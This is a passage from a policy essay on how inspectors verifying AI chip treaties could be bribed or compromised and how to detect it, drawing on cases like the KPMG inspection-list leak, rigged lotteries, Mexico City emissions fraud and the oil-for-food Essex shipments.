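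The second inspector needs enough skill to understand what she is watching. If a technician connects a monitor to the wrong cable, a diplomat watching him will confirm that he connected it without knowing that the cable is wrong. For technical work, both people would have to know how the equipment should look, and each should be able to stop the job.

The punishment study also found that penalties for the whole group deterred cheating more than penalties for individuals. An inspectorate should be careful about copying this, because if it dismissed both partners whenever one took a bribe, an honest inspector who learned of her partner's bribe would have a strong reason to say nothing. Exempting anyone who reports promptly could reduce this problem, though the honest inspector might still worry that nobody would believe her.

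### Lists, draws and test tools

Even an independent pair of inspectors can fail if the site knows they are coming. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms, keeps its list of planned inspections secret so that firms cannot tidy their files first. Between 2015 and 2017, people with access to the lists passed them to KPMG, one of the world's four largest accounting firms. Brian Sweet took confidential material when he left the regulator for KPMG, and former colleagues later supplied more. One of them, Jeffrey Wada, was hoping for a job at KPMG.

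KPMG staff used the information to recheck audits that the regulator was about to inspect. In 2019 a jury convicted Wada and a senior KPMG partner, David Middendorf, of wire fraud, and KPMG paid $50 million to settle a regulatory case that also covered cheating on training exams. An appeals court later held in another case that a regulator's confidential plans were not the kind of property that the fraud laws protect. Prosecutors then dropped the case against Wada and Middendorf, and the court threw out their convictions.

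A treaty or law on compute verification should make leaking an inspection list an offence in its own right, so that prosecutors don't have to prove that a list is property. The inspectorate can also limit how much a single leak reveals by choosing a site each week instead of planning, say, 50 visits at the start of the year. An insider would then have to leak repeatedly, and each leak would be another chance to get caught.

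Choosing sites at random makes them harder to predict, but the person who runs the draw could rig it. Eddie Tipton was information security director at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which served American state lotteries. He secretly altered the software that picked winning numbers so that he could predict the results of certain draws. He and people close to him held winning tickets in several states. In 2017 he pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison.

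Tipton's changes affected only a few draws, so ordinary tests for randomness were unlikely to reveal them. He was also unusually hard for the lottery to catch because his job was to protect the system from this kind of tampering.

Inspectors' tools can be just as dangerous. In the early 1990s, Ronald Harris checked the software in gambling machines for the Nevada Gaming Control Board. He tampered with the board's own test equipment so that it altered some of the machines it was supposed to check, which let accomplices win on them. Honest colleagues who used the equipment correctly would have spread his changes without knowing it. Harris was caught in 1995 after an accomplice won a large prize in Atlantic City at keno, a lottery-like game whose numbers Harris had learned to predict.

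An AI inspectorate could have one team build its chip readers, another examine their software and a third keep a reference copy of it. Before each trip, inspectors would check that the software on their devices matched the reference copy. They could also read a sample of serial numbers with a device from a different supplier, so that a single dishonest programmer could compromise one device but not both.

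The inspectorate could also run its draws without trusting any one person or machine. Suppose it has 40 sites, and two rival officials each choose a long secret number. Both first publish a digital fingerprint of their number, so that neither can change it later. They then reveal the numbers, add them, and divide the sum by 40, and the remainder gives the site. To illustrate with short numbers, 17 and 31 add up to 48, which leaves a remainder of 8, so the inspectors visit site 8.

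If either official chooses a number at random and keeps it secret, the other cannot steer the choice of site. But the official who reveals last can work out the site first, and might refuse to reveal a number that selects an unwanted one. The rules could treat a refusal as a violation or let the other official choose the site. An official from the inspected country should not take part, since she would learn the destination before the inspectors set off.

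### How much technology can replace people

Chips and cryptography could take over checking from people, who can leak lists and tamper with tools. A chip can measure how long messages take to travel between it and servers in known places, which limits how far away it can be. It signs its replies with a private key, a secret number that proves which chip sent them. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem, because someone who extracts it can make a chip in one country appear to be in another.

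This would still have been hard for the group in the New York case, who allegedly needed only copied labels and a hair dryer. Remote checks also leave no inspector on site to bribe. But different people still put the keys into the chips at the factory, run the servers that measure the delays, and decide what to do when a chip stops replying. A smuggler could approach one of them instead, and with a stolen method for extracting keys might hide thousands of chips.

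Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a more ambitious plan for monitoring data centres in rival countries. Devices called network taps would copy the data passing between AI servers. The data centre would keep the copies, and the inspecting country would receive only digital fingerprints of them. The inspecting country could later ask for a random sample of the copies. The data centre would put the sample into a secure room cut off from all networks, where computers would rerun the work and release only an answer that both countries had agreed to share.

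This arrangement separates collecting the evidence from judging it. Once the fingerprints had been sent abroad, a bribed technician could not alter the records without risking detection. The data centre would not know which records it would have to produce, so to cheat it would need to falsify all of them convincingly beforehand. Devices from different suppliers would do the same calculation and compare results, so neither country would have to trust the other's chips.

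Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection wherever possible, partly because the system would have to screen millions of pieces of work a day, too many for human inspectors. Cankaya also aims to keep the cost of the extra equipment below 10%, and ideally below 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

But the proposal still needs people. It requires physical security, with continuous monitoring of who enters the building, which devices they touch and how the taps are wired. Inspectors would also examine seals and some of the simpler components from time to time. Without these checks, a data centre could run a cable around the tap, and the inspecting country would receive genuine records of only part of the traffic.

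Cankaya also lists compromised inspectors and guards as one way for the inspecting country to steal secrets, and suggests forming teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other. Given the experiments on pairs, different backgrounds may not be enough if members live together for months and report to the same manager.

People would still have to make some of the hardest decisions. If a fingerprint fails to match, the cause could be cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. The two countries would need to agree in advance on how to investigate. An official who can attribute mismatches to faulty software is just as worth bribing as one who can change "200 chips missing" to "minor discrepancies".

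Technology would still make some kinds of corruption, such as editing stored records, much harder. A small group of installers, guards and investigators is easier to vet than a large force of inspectors, but the group's mistakes and betrayals would affect every site that used the same equipment.

### Sharing control of a key

A verification system that uses digital signatures needs someone to guard its most important private keys. One of the best-known examples of shared control over such keys is in the internet's domain name system, which translates names like "example.com" into numeric addresses. Digital signatures help computers detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures leads back to a single root key.

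The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) uses this key at ceremonies about four times a year, at secure sites in California and Virginia. The key stays inside a tamper-resistant device in a safe. The smart cards that activate the device are in locked boxes inside a second safe. At each site, seven trusted volunteers from the internet community hold the keys to the boxes, and at least three of them must take part. Different employees open the two safes. Everyone follows a published script, and witnesses watch in the room and online.

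The number of people required involves a trade-off. Suppose each of seven holders has an independent 20% chance of being compromised. If three holders can activate the key, three corrupt ones are enough to misuse it, but five would have to refuse before the honest holders could not use it. Raising the requirement reverses this:

| Holders needed, out of seven | Chance that compromised holders can misuse the key | Chance that they can block its use |
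|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 14.8% |

For a treaty between the United States and China, an inspectorate could give three shares of the key to each country and one to a neutral body. If using the key required four shares, either country could use it with the neutral holder's help and without the other country. If it required five, at least one holder from each country would have to agree. But all three holders from either country could then block its use together, which gives each government another veto. The inspectorate might accept that veto for changing the software in its monitors but not for ordering an urgent inspection.

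When the pandemic stopped most travel in 2020, ICANN could not bring its volunteers together. Several sent their box keys to ICANN staff in tamper-evident bags and followed the ceremony remotely. ICANN planned the change openly, and not making it would have risked disrupting a system that the whole internet uses. But for that ceremony, employees of one organisation held keys that outsiders normally hold. An AI inspectorate should decide beforehand who may approve such an exception, since a government could create the need for one by closing its borders.

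Sharing a key also does not ensure that people sign the right thing. If seven holders approve a software update that none of them can read, the engineer who wrote it has most of the power. Independent programmers from both countries would have to examine the update first. The holders would then check that its digital fingerprint matched that of the approved version.

An inspectorate also could not hold a ceremony for each of the millions of keys inside individual chips. Machines at the factory would have to create those keys, and the holders could protect only the master key used to certify them. The inspectorate would still need people at the factory to make sure that nobody copied the chips' keys or gave the same key to two chips.

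## Finding a compromised inspector

A verification body can discover a false pass by repeating the visit or by spotting unusual patterns in an inspector's results. It can also compare her report with data she does not control, or hear from a colleague or outsider who knows what happened.

### Repeating the visit

Suppose the body makes back-checks on a random share r of all visits, and each back-check has a chance s of exposing a false pass. If an inspector files n false passes, the chance of catching at least one is

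1 − (1 − rs)^n

If r is 10% and s is 80%, the body has an 8% chance of finding any given false pass and a 56.6% chance of finding at least one of ten. An inspector would have to file 28 false passes before the chance of finding at least one reached 90%.

Back-checks are therefore best at catching people who cheat routinely, as many auditors did in Gujarat, but a smuggler may need only one false pass. In the Taiwan case, a single inspection allegedly cleared the way for 130 servers, and back-checks on 10% of visits would have had a 92% chance of missing it.

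The body could concentrate its back-checks on the largest orders. With 100 visits and 10 back-checks a year, it could recheck all five of the biggest orders and spread the other five back-checks over the remaining 95 visits. It would then find a false pass on one of those five orders 80% of the time and one on a smaller order about 4% of the time. Buyers would soon learn to order just below the threshold, so the body would do better to raise the chance of a back-check gradually with the size of the order.

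The body has much less control over s, because a staged site may fool the second team too. In the New York case, the group allegedly reused replica servers from a company audit when the Commerce Department inspected. If s fell from 80% to 20%, the chance of catching at least one of ten false passes would fall from 56.6% to 18.3%. Even 18.3% may be too high, because the formula assumes that back-checks are independent, and replicas that fool one team will probably fool the next. The second team should therefore run a different test from the first, such as choosing a few servers and having them do a short calculation.

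A failed back-check also doesn't prove that the first inspector lied, since the owner may have moved the servers after she left. Photographs and readings that reached headquarters during her visit would help show which happened.

### Donor cars in Mexico City

Mexico City's vehicle emissions tests show how much a regulator can learn from results it already has. In 2003 its Federal District had 80 licensed test centres, almost all private. A computer read each car's exhaust directly, so technicians could not type in a false number. Cameras filmed the work, and government inspectors made unannounced visits.

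But technicians still entered the car's registration details by hand. For a bribe, a technician could measure a clean car (an *auto madrina*, or donor car) twice and file the second reading under a dirty car's registration.

Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, developed a way to detect this. Two readings from the same car tend to be more alike than readings from two different cars. At an honest centre, one car's reading should not help predict the next car's, once you allow for things like the cars' age, make and mileage. In simplified form, Oliva estimated

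reading = γ × previous reading in the same lane + effects of the car, time and lane + error

A value of γ clearly above zero suggests that the centre was using donor cars. In a working paper with the same title, Oliva (2012) found statistically significant evidence of this at 63 of the 80 centres. If every centre had been honest, chance would have flagged about four. Consecutive readings resembled each other more when the tests were less than five minutes apart, as you would expect if the same car had stayed hooked up. At the more suspicious centres, a car's age also predicted its recorded emissions less accurately, probably because many readings came from a different car.

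Undercover reporters had found much the same thing in 2002, when they took a car with substandard emissions to seven randomly chosen centres and got a certificate at six of them for "tips" of $5 to $40.

The statistical test could flag a centre but not a particular driver or technician. A flag would therefore be a good reason to send investigators to the centre, but not to punish anyone who worked there. Oliva built a separate model of how drivers decide whether to retest or pay a bribe, and used it to estimate that 9.6% of car owners paid a bribe of about $20.

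The test also depends on cheaters not knowing about it, because it relies on technicians using the donor car for consecutive readings. A technician who tested an honest customer's car between uses of the donor car would be harder to catch. Somebody also has to act on the results. The environment ministry already collected every centre's readings on one network, but in 2016 the Mexican government was still announcing measures against corruption at the centres, according to *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016).

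Server inspections could have the same weakness, with a genuine reading attached to the wrong machine. An analyst could look for two halls with identical power readings, or photographs that appear in more than one report. A list of 10,000 serial numbers in the same order as the owner's declaration would also be suspicious, especially if the inspector claims to have read them all in an hour.

A compromised inspector would be much harder to spot from her overall record. Oliva had data on 1.6 million vehicles, whereas an inspector of AI compute might make 15 visits a year. If honest inspectors find a discrepancy on 20% of visits, each has a 3.5% chance of finding nothing in 15 visits. But among 20 honest inspectors, the chance that at least one finds nothing all year is about 51%. A compromised inspector who protects only one company could also report problems everywhere else, so her overall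 record would look normal.

### The captain of the Essex

The UN hired a company called Saybolt to measure Iraq's oil exports under the oil-for-food programme. The Independent Inquiry Committee, led by the former US central banker Paul Volcker, concluded in *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) that Iraq had bribed Saybolt's team leader at Mina al-Bakr, an offshore terminal. The scheme involved only two shipments, and the team leader denied taking bribes.

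In May and August 2001, the tanker Essex loaded the 1.8 million barrels that the UN had approved for each trip. The team leader helped oversee the measurement of this oil, which Saybolt then certified. After each certification, the ship loaded more than 200,000 extra barrels that Saybolt did not report. The certified figure may have been accurate for the oil loaded first, but if the committee is right, the certification was a false pass because it left out the rest.

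According to the committee, the team leader received $86,119 in September 2001 and $19,700 in March 2002, or $105,819 in total. Iraq earned nearly €9.4 million from the extra oil, so the bribe cost only about 1% of the proceeds. The bribe was also less than the $150,000 that would tempt the inspector in the earlier worked example.

The evidence included statements by Iraqi officials, Iraqi government letters and a $5,000 cash deposit that the team leader made in Lisbon in March 2002. He said he routinely travelled with that much cash. A representative of the oil trader said the team leader had written the combined totals on a separate form but refused to sign it. The figures on the forms resembled the team leader's handwriting, though the committee did not consider this conclusive. By October 2005 no country had charged anyone over the Essex.

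The ship's captain, Theofanis Chiladakis, exposed the scheme. In September 2001 he wrote to one of the UN officials who oversaw the oil sales, enclosing two sets of bills of lading (receipts for cargo), one for the approved oil and one for the extra. The smugglers had kept accurate records of the extra oil, probably because the buyer and seller needed them to work out payment.

The UN handled his letter badly. The day after receiving it, officials passed the letter and its attachments to Saybolt, which employed the man it implicated. Saybolt investigated itself, relied largely on the team leader's own statements, and cleared its staff within about a week. The UN office running the programme adopted these findings, although a UN lawyer warned that the UN had to investigate for itself. The head of the office also put the allegations to Iraq's ambassador before telling the Security Council committee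 that supervised the sanctions.

The second alleged payment came about five months after the captain's letter reached the UN, while the team leader was still working in Iraq. Probe International (2005) reported that he was still a Saybolt employee in February 2005, when a US senator named him. Saybolt then suspended him, and he resigned.

Better measurements might have exposed the extra oil without the captain's help. According to *Testimony of John Denson, Saybolt General Counsel* (2005), Mina al-Bakr had no reliable meters, and wars had damaged its storage tanks. Inspectors there worked out the load from the ship's own records and the empty space left in its tanks. At Ceyhan, the Turkish port that also exported Iraqi oil, they could compare the load with the amount that had left the shore tanks.

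Denson said that Saybolt had recommended measuring the oil again where each ship unloaded, but the UN did not do so. A second measurement would have shown about two million barrels instead of 1.8 million. To hide the difference, Iraq would have had to corrupt people in another country as well.

After the captain's report, Saybolt told its inspectors to stay aboard each ship until it left port. If a ship did not leave immediately, they put numbered seals on its loading valves. An AI inspectorate would need similar rules for the time between counting a hall's chips and sealing it.

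### Orders and electricity

For AI servers, electricity can provide the kind of outside check that Mina al-Bakr lacked. A buyer needs enough power and floor space to run the servers it orders, and an analyst can often learn about both without asking the inspector.

The New York case has led to a dispute over this kind of comparison. Bloomberg identified the indictment's "Company-1" as OBON, a Bangkok firm, according to Quartz (2026). The indictment does not name OBON, and as of May 2026 US authorities had not publicly accused it of wrongdoing. Thairath Online reports that OBON's registered business was trading in computers and computer parts. In May 2024 OBON said it would put Nvidia servers in a small Bangkok data centre, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Alibaba denies having any relationship with OBON or using banned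 Nvidia chips.

Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that OBON allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers but did not have the 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity needed to house them. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. According to the article, officials thought Nvidia should have noticed the mismatch.

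A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose an average server cost $350,000 and used 10 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment added 30% to the power use. Then $2.5 billion would buy about 7,100 servers, which would need about 93 megawatts. A two-megawatt data centre could run only about 150 of them. An analyst could do this calculation before anyone visited the site, and a bribed inspector could not change the result.

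Nvidia defended startups' growth plans and added that startups can use servers as assets to raise money and secure data-centre space. This is reasonable, since companies do order equipment before their buildings are ready, and a seller that insisted on finished data centres would turn away honest customers. But the argument is much weaker for $2.5 billion of servers than for the first hundred servers. A seller could deliver them in batches, requiring proof before each new batch that the previous one was running and that there was enough power for the next. This would delay some of an honest startup's servers, but a smuggler would have to keep the first batch running to get the second.

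A government could make the same comparison for a whole country, which might reveal smuggling spread across many small buyers. Engadget quotes Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, who said he never got a "straight answer" about how Southeast Asia could use so many chips if none were for customers in China.

Measuring a site's electricity use is better for detecting an empty hall than a few missing racks. The owner could also run older chips or electric heaters to draw the expected power. A host state could order its electricity company to supply false figures, so foreign inspectors would want their own meters or satellite images of the site's cooling equipment.

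### Location signals and shipping records

Location signals, such as those from Nvidia's planned software, could expose a false pass months after the inspector's visit, as long as someone outside the sales department received the warnings.

A missing signal is harder to interpret than a signal from the wrong country, because the server might have been smuggled, but it might also be in a warehouse or under repair. If 1% of a company's 10,000 servers were offline in an ordinary week, 100 silent servers would mean very little. 74 servers from the same delivery going silent on the same day would be much more suspicious. The verification body could set a date by which new servers must connect, and visit the buyer if they don't.

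Shipping records help only if someone collected the right ones at the time. Malaysia has been investigating whether a subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company on Nvidia's block list, re-exported AI hardware imported for local data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, months of work had not established whether it did. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. Malaysia only began requiring permits for these exports in July 2025, so earlier shipments may have left little official trace.

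In November 2026 Megaspeed said it had hired a US law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance. It did not disclose how many chips it owned. The count may be honest, but Megaspeed chose the firm and presumably pays it, so a government should compare the count with sales records from Nvidia and the server makers before relying on it.

Someone also has to add up the records across transactions. Singapore has charged a director of one company, who was also an executive at another, over the purchase of 917 servers in 41 transactions. The transactions averaged about 22 servers each, so someone who saw only one would not have known the total. The charges are allegations, and investigators have not found that the servers reached China.

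The analysts should get sales, customs and electricity records directly from the people who keep them. If the inspector collects the records, she can leave out any that contradict her report.

### Tips, rewards and false accusations

Investigators can learn from data that servers are missing, but they may still need a person to explain who knew. Colleagues, drivers, warehouse workers and accountants may each see part of a scheme.

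Many people who know about a compromised inspector will stay silent if reporting could cost them their jobs. According to Fraud Intelligence's *UN oil for food*, the UN responded to Volcker's findings by introducing whistleblower rules and planning an Ethics Office to protect staff who report misconduct. Rules that protect only staff would not have covered the captain of the Essex, who worked for neither the UN nor Saybolt. An AI inspectorate should accept reports from anyone and send them to investigators outside both the inspector's department and the inspected party's government. Investigators should be able to question an anonymous source without learning her name. They should also avoid passing on her original documents, because a photograph or invoice may reveal who had access to it.

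Rewards could compete with the money that smugglers pay for silence. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. An informant who received 10% of the value of the 56 servers that Taiwan seized, at $550,000 each, would get about $3.1 million. That is more than the $2.12 million bribe in the earlier example, and the smuggler would have to worry about everyone who might claim the reward.

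Large rewards have drawbacks too. If the reward grows with the size of the scheme, someone who discovers it early may let it grow before reporting it. The inspectorate could pay less to people who delay without a good reason. Some people would also invent accusations or encourage a colleague to take a bribe. The inspectorate should therefore pay only after other evidence confirms the report, and give nothing to anyone who set up the offence.

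Even without rewards, many accusations may be false. An inspected party has a reason to get rid of a strict inspector, and colleagues hold grudges or misread what they see. Suppose an inspectorate has 200 staff, five of them compromised. If 40% of the compromised staff and 3% of the honest staff are accused in a year, about two accusations will be correct and about six will be false.

An accusation should therefore lead to an investigation, not dismissal. The inspectorate could quietly move the accused inspector to other work on full pay while investigators recheck some of her sites and examine records that predate the accusation. They should then show her as much of the evidence as they can without exposing the source, and let her respond. If they clear her, she should get her old job back, because otherwise a company could remove any inspector it disliked by sending an anonymous letter.

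### Reopening the files

Once investigators have good evidence against an inspector, they should copy her files and messages before she knows about it, then cut off her access. People outside her department, and outside her employer if it is a private company, should run the investigation.

Investigators who find one false pass should expect to find more. If back-checks catch each false pass with a probability of 8%, they miss about 11 or 12 on average for every one they catch. This average is weak evidence about any individual inspector, who may have lied only once, but it is a good reason not to take her word for that.

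The inspectorate should then list everything she handled, including counts, seals, destruction certificates and site assignments. Suppose she made 20 visits a year for seven years, covering 40 sites. Sending two inspectors to recount each site would take 80 visits, counting each inspector's visit separately. If the inspectorate had 20 inspectors who each made 20 visits a year, that would be a fifth of its annual capacity.

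It could begin with the destruction certificates and the largest sites, and visit several sites at once so that they did not learn of the recounts in advance. Until the recounts were finished, it would have to treat the chips she had certified as unverified. If each site had 5,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 chips, or 200 times the 1,000 H100s in the earlier example of a forbidden training run.

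A new count of the chips would show what is in the hall now but not what was there three years ago. The owner might have returned borrowed chips since then, or used chips for a forbidden run and then put them back to ordinary work. Investigators would need old power records, activity logs and shipping documents, so the inspectorate should keep copies of these for at least as long as any inspector is likely to serve.

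They should also review reports she signed with a partner, visits by people she trained, and sites where she found violations. A compromised inspector might have invented a shortage to hurt a competitor of whoever was paying her, so the company she accused should get a recount too.

Offering her leniency, as prosecutors reportedly did in the Taiwan case, could save investigators a lot of this work if she reveals who paid her and which reports were false. But she will be tempted to admit only what they already know, so they should still recount a random sample of the sites she says she reported honestly, and withdraw the deal if they find she lied.
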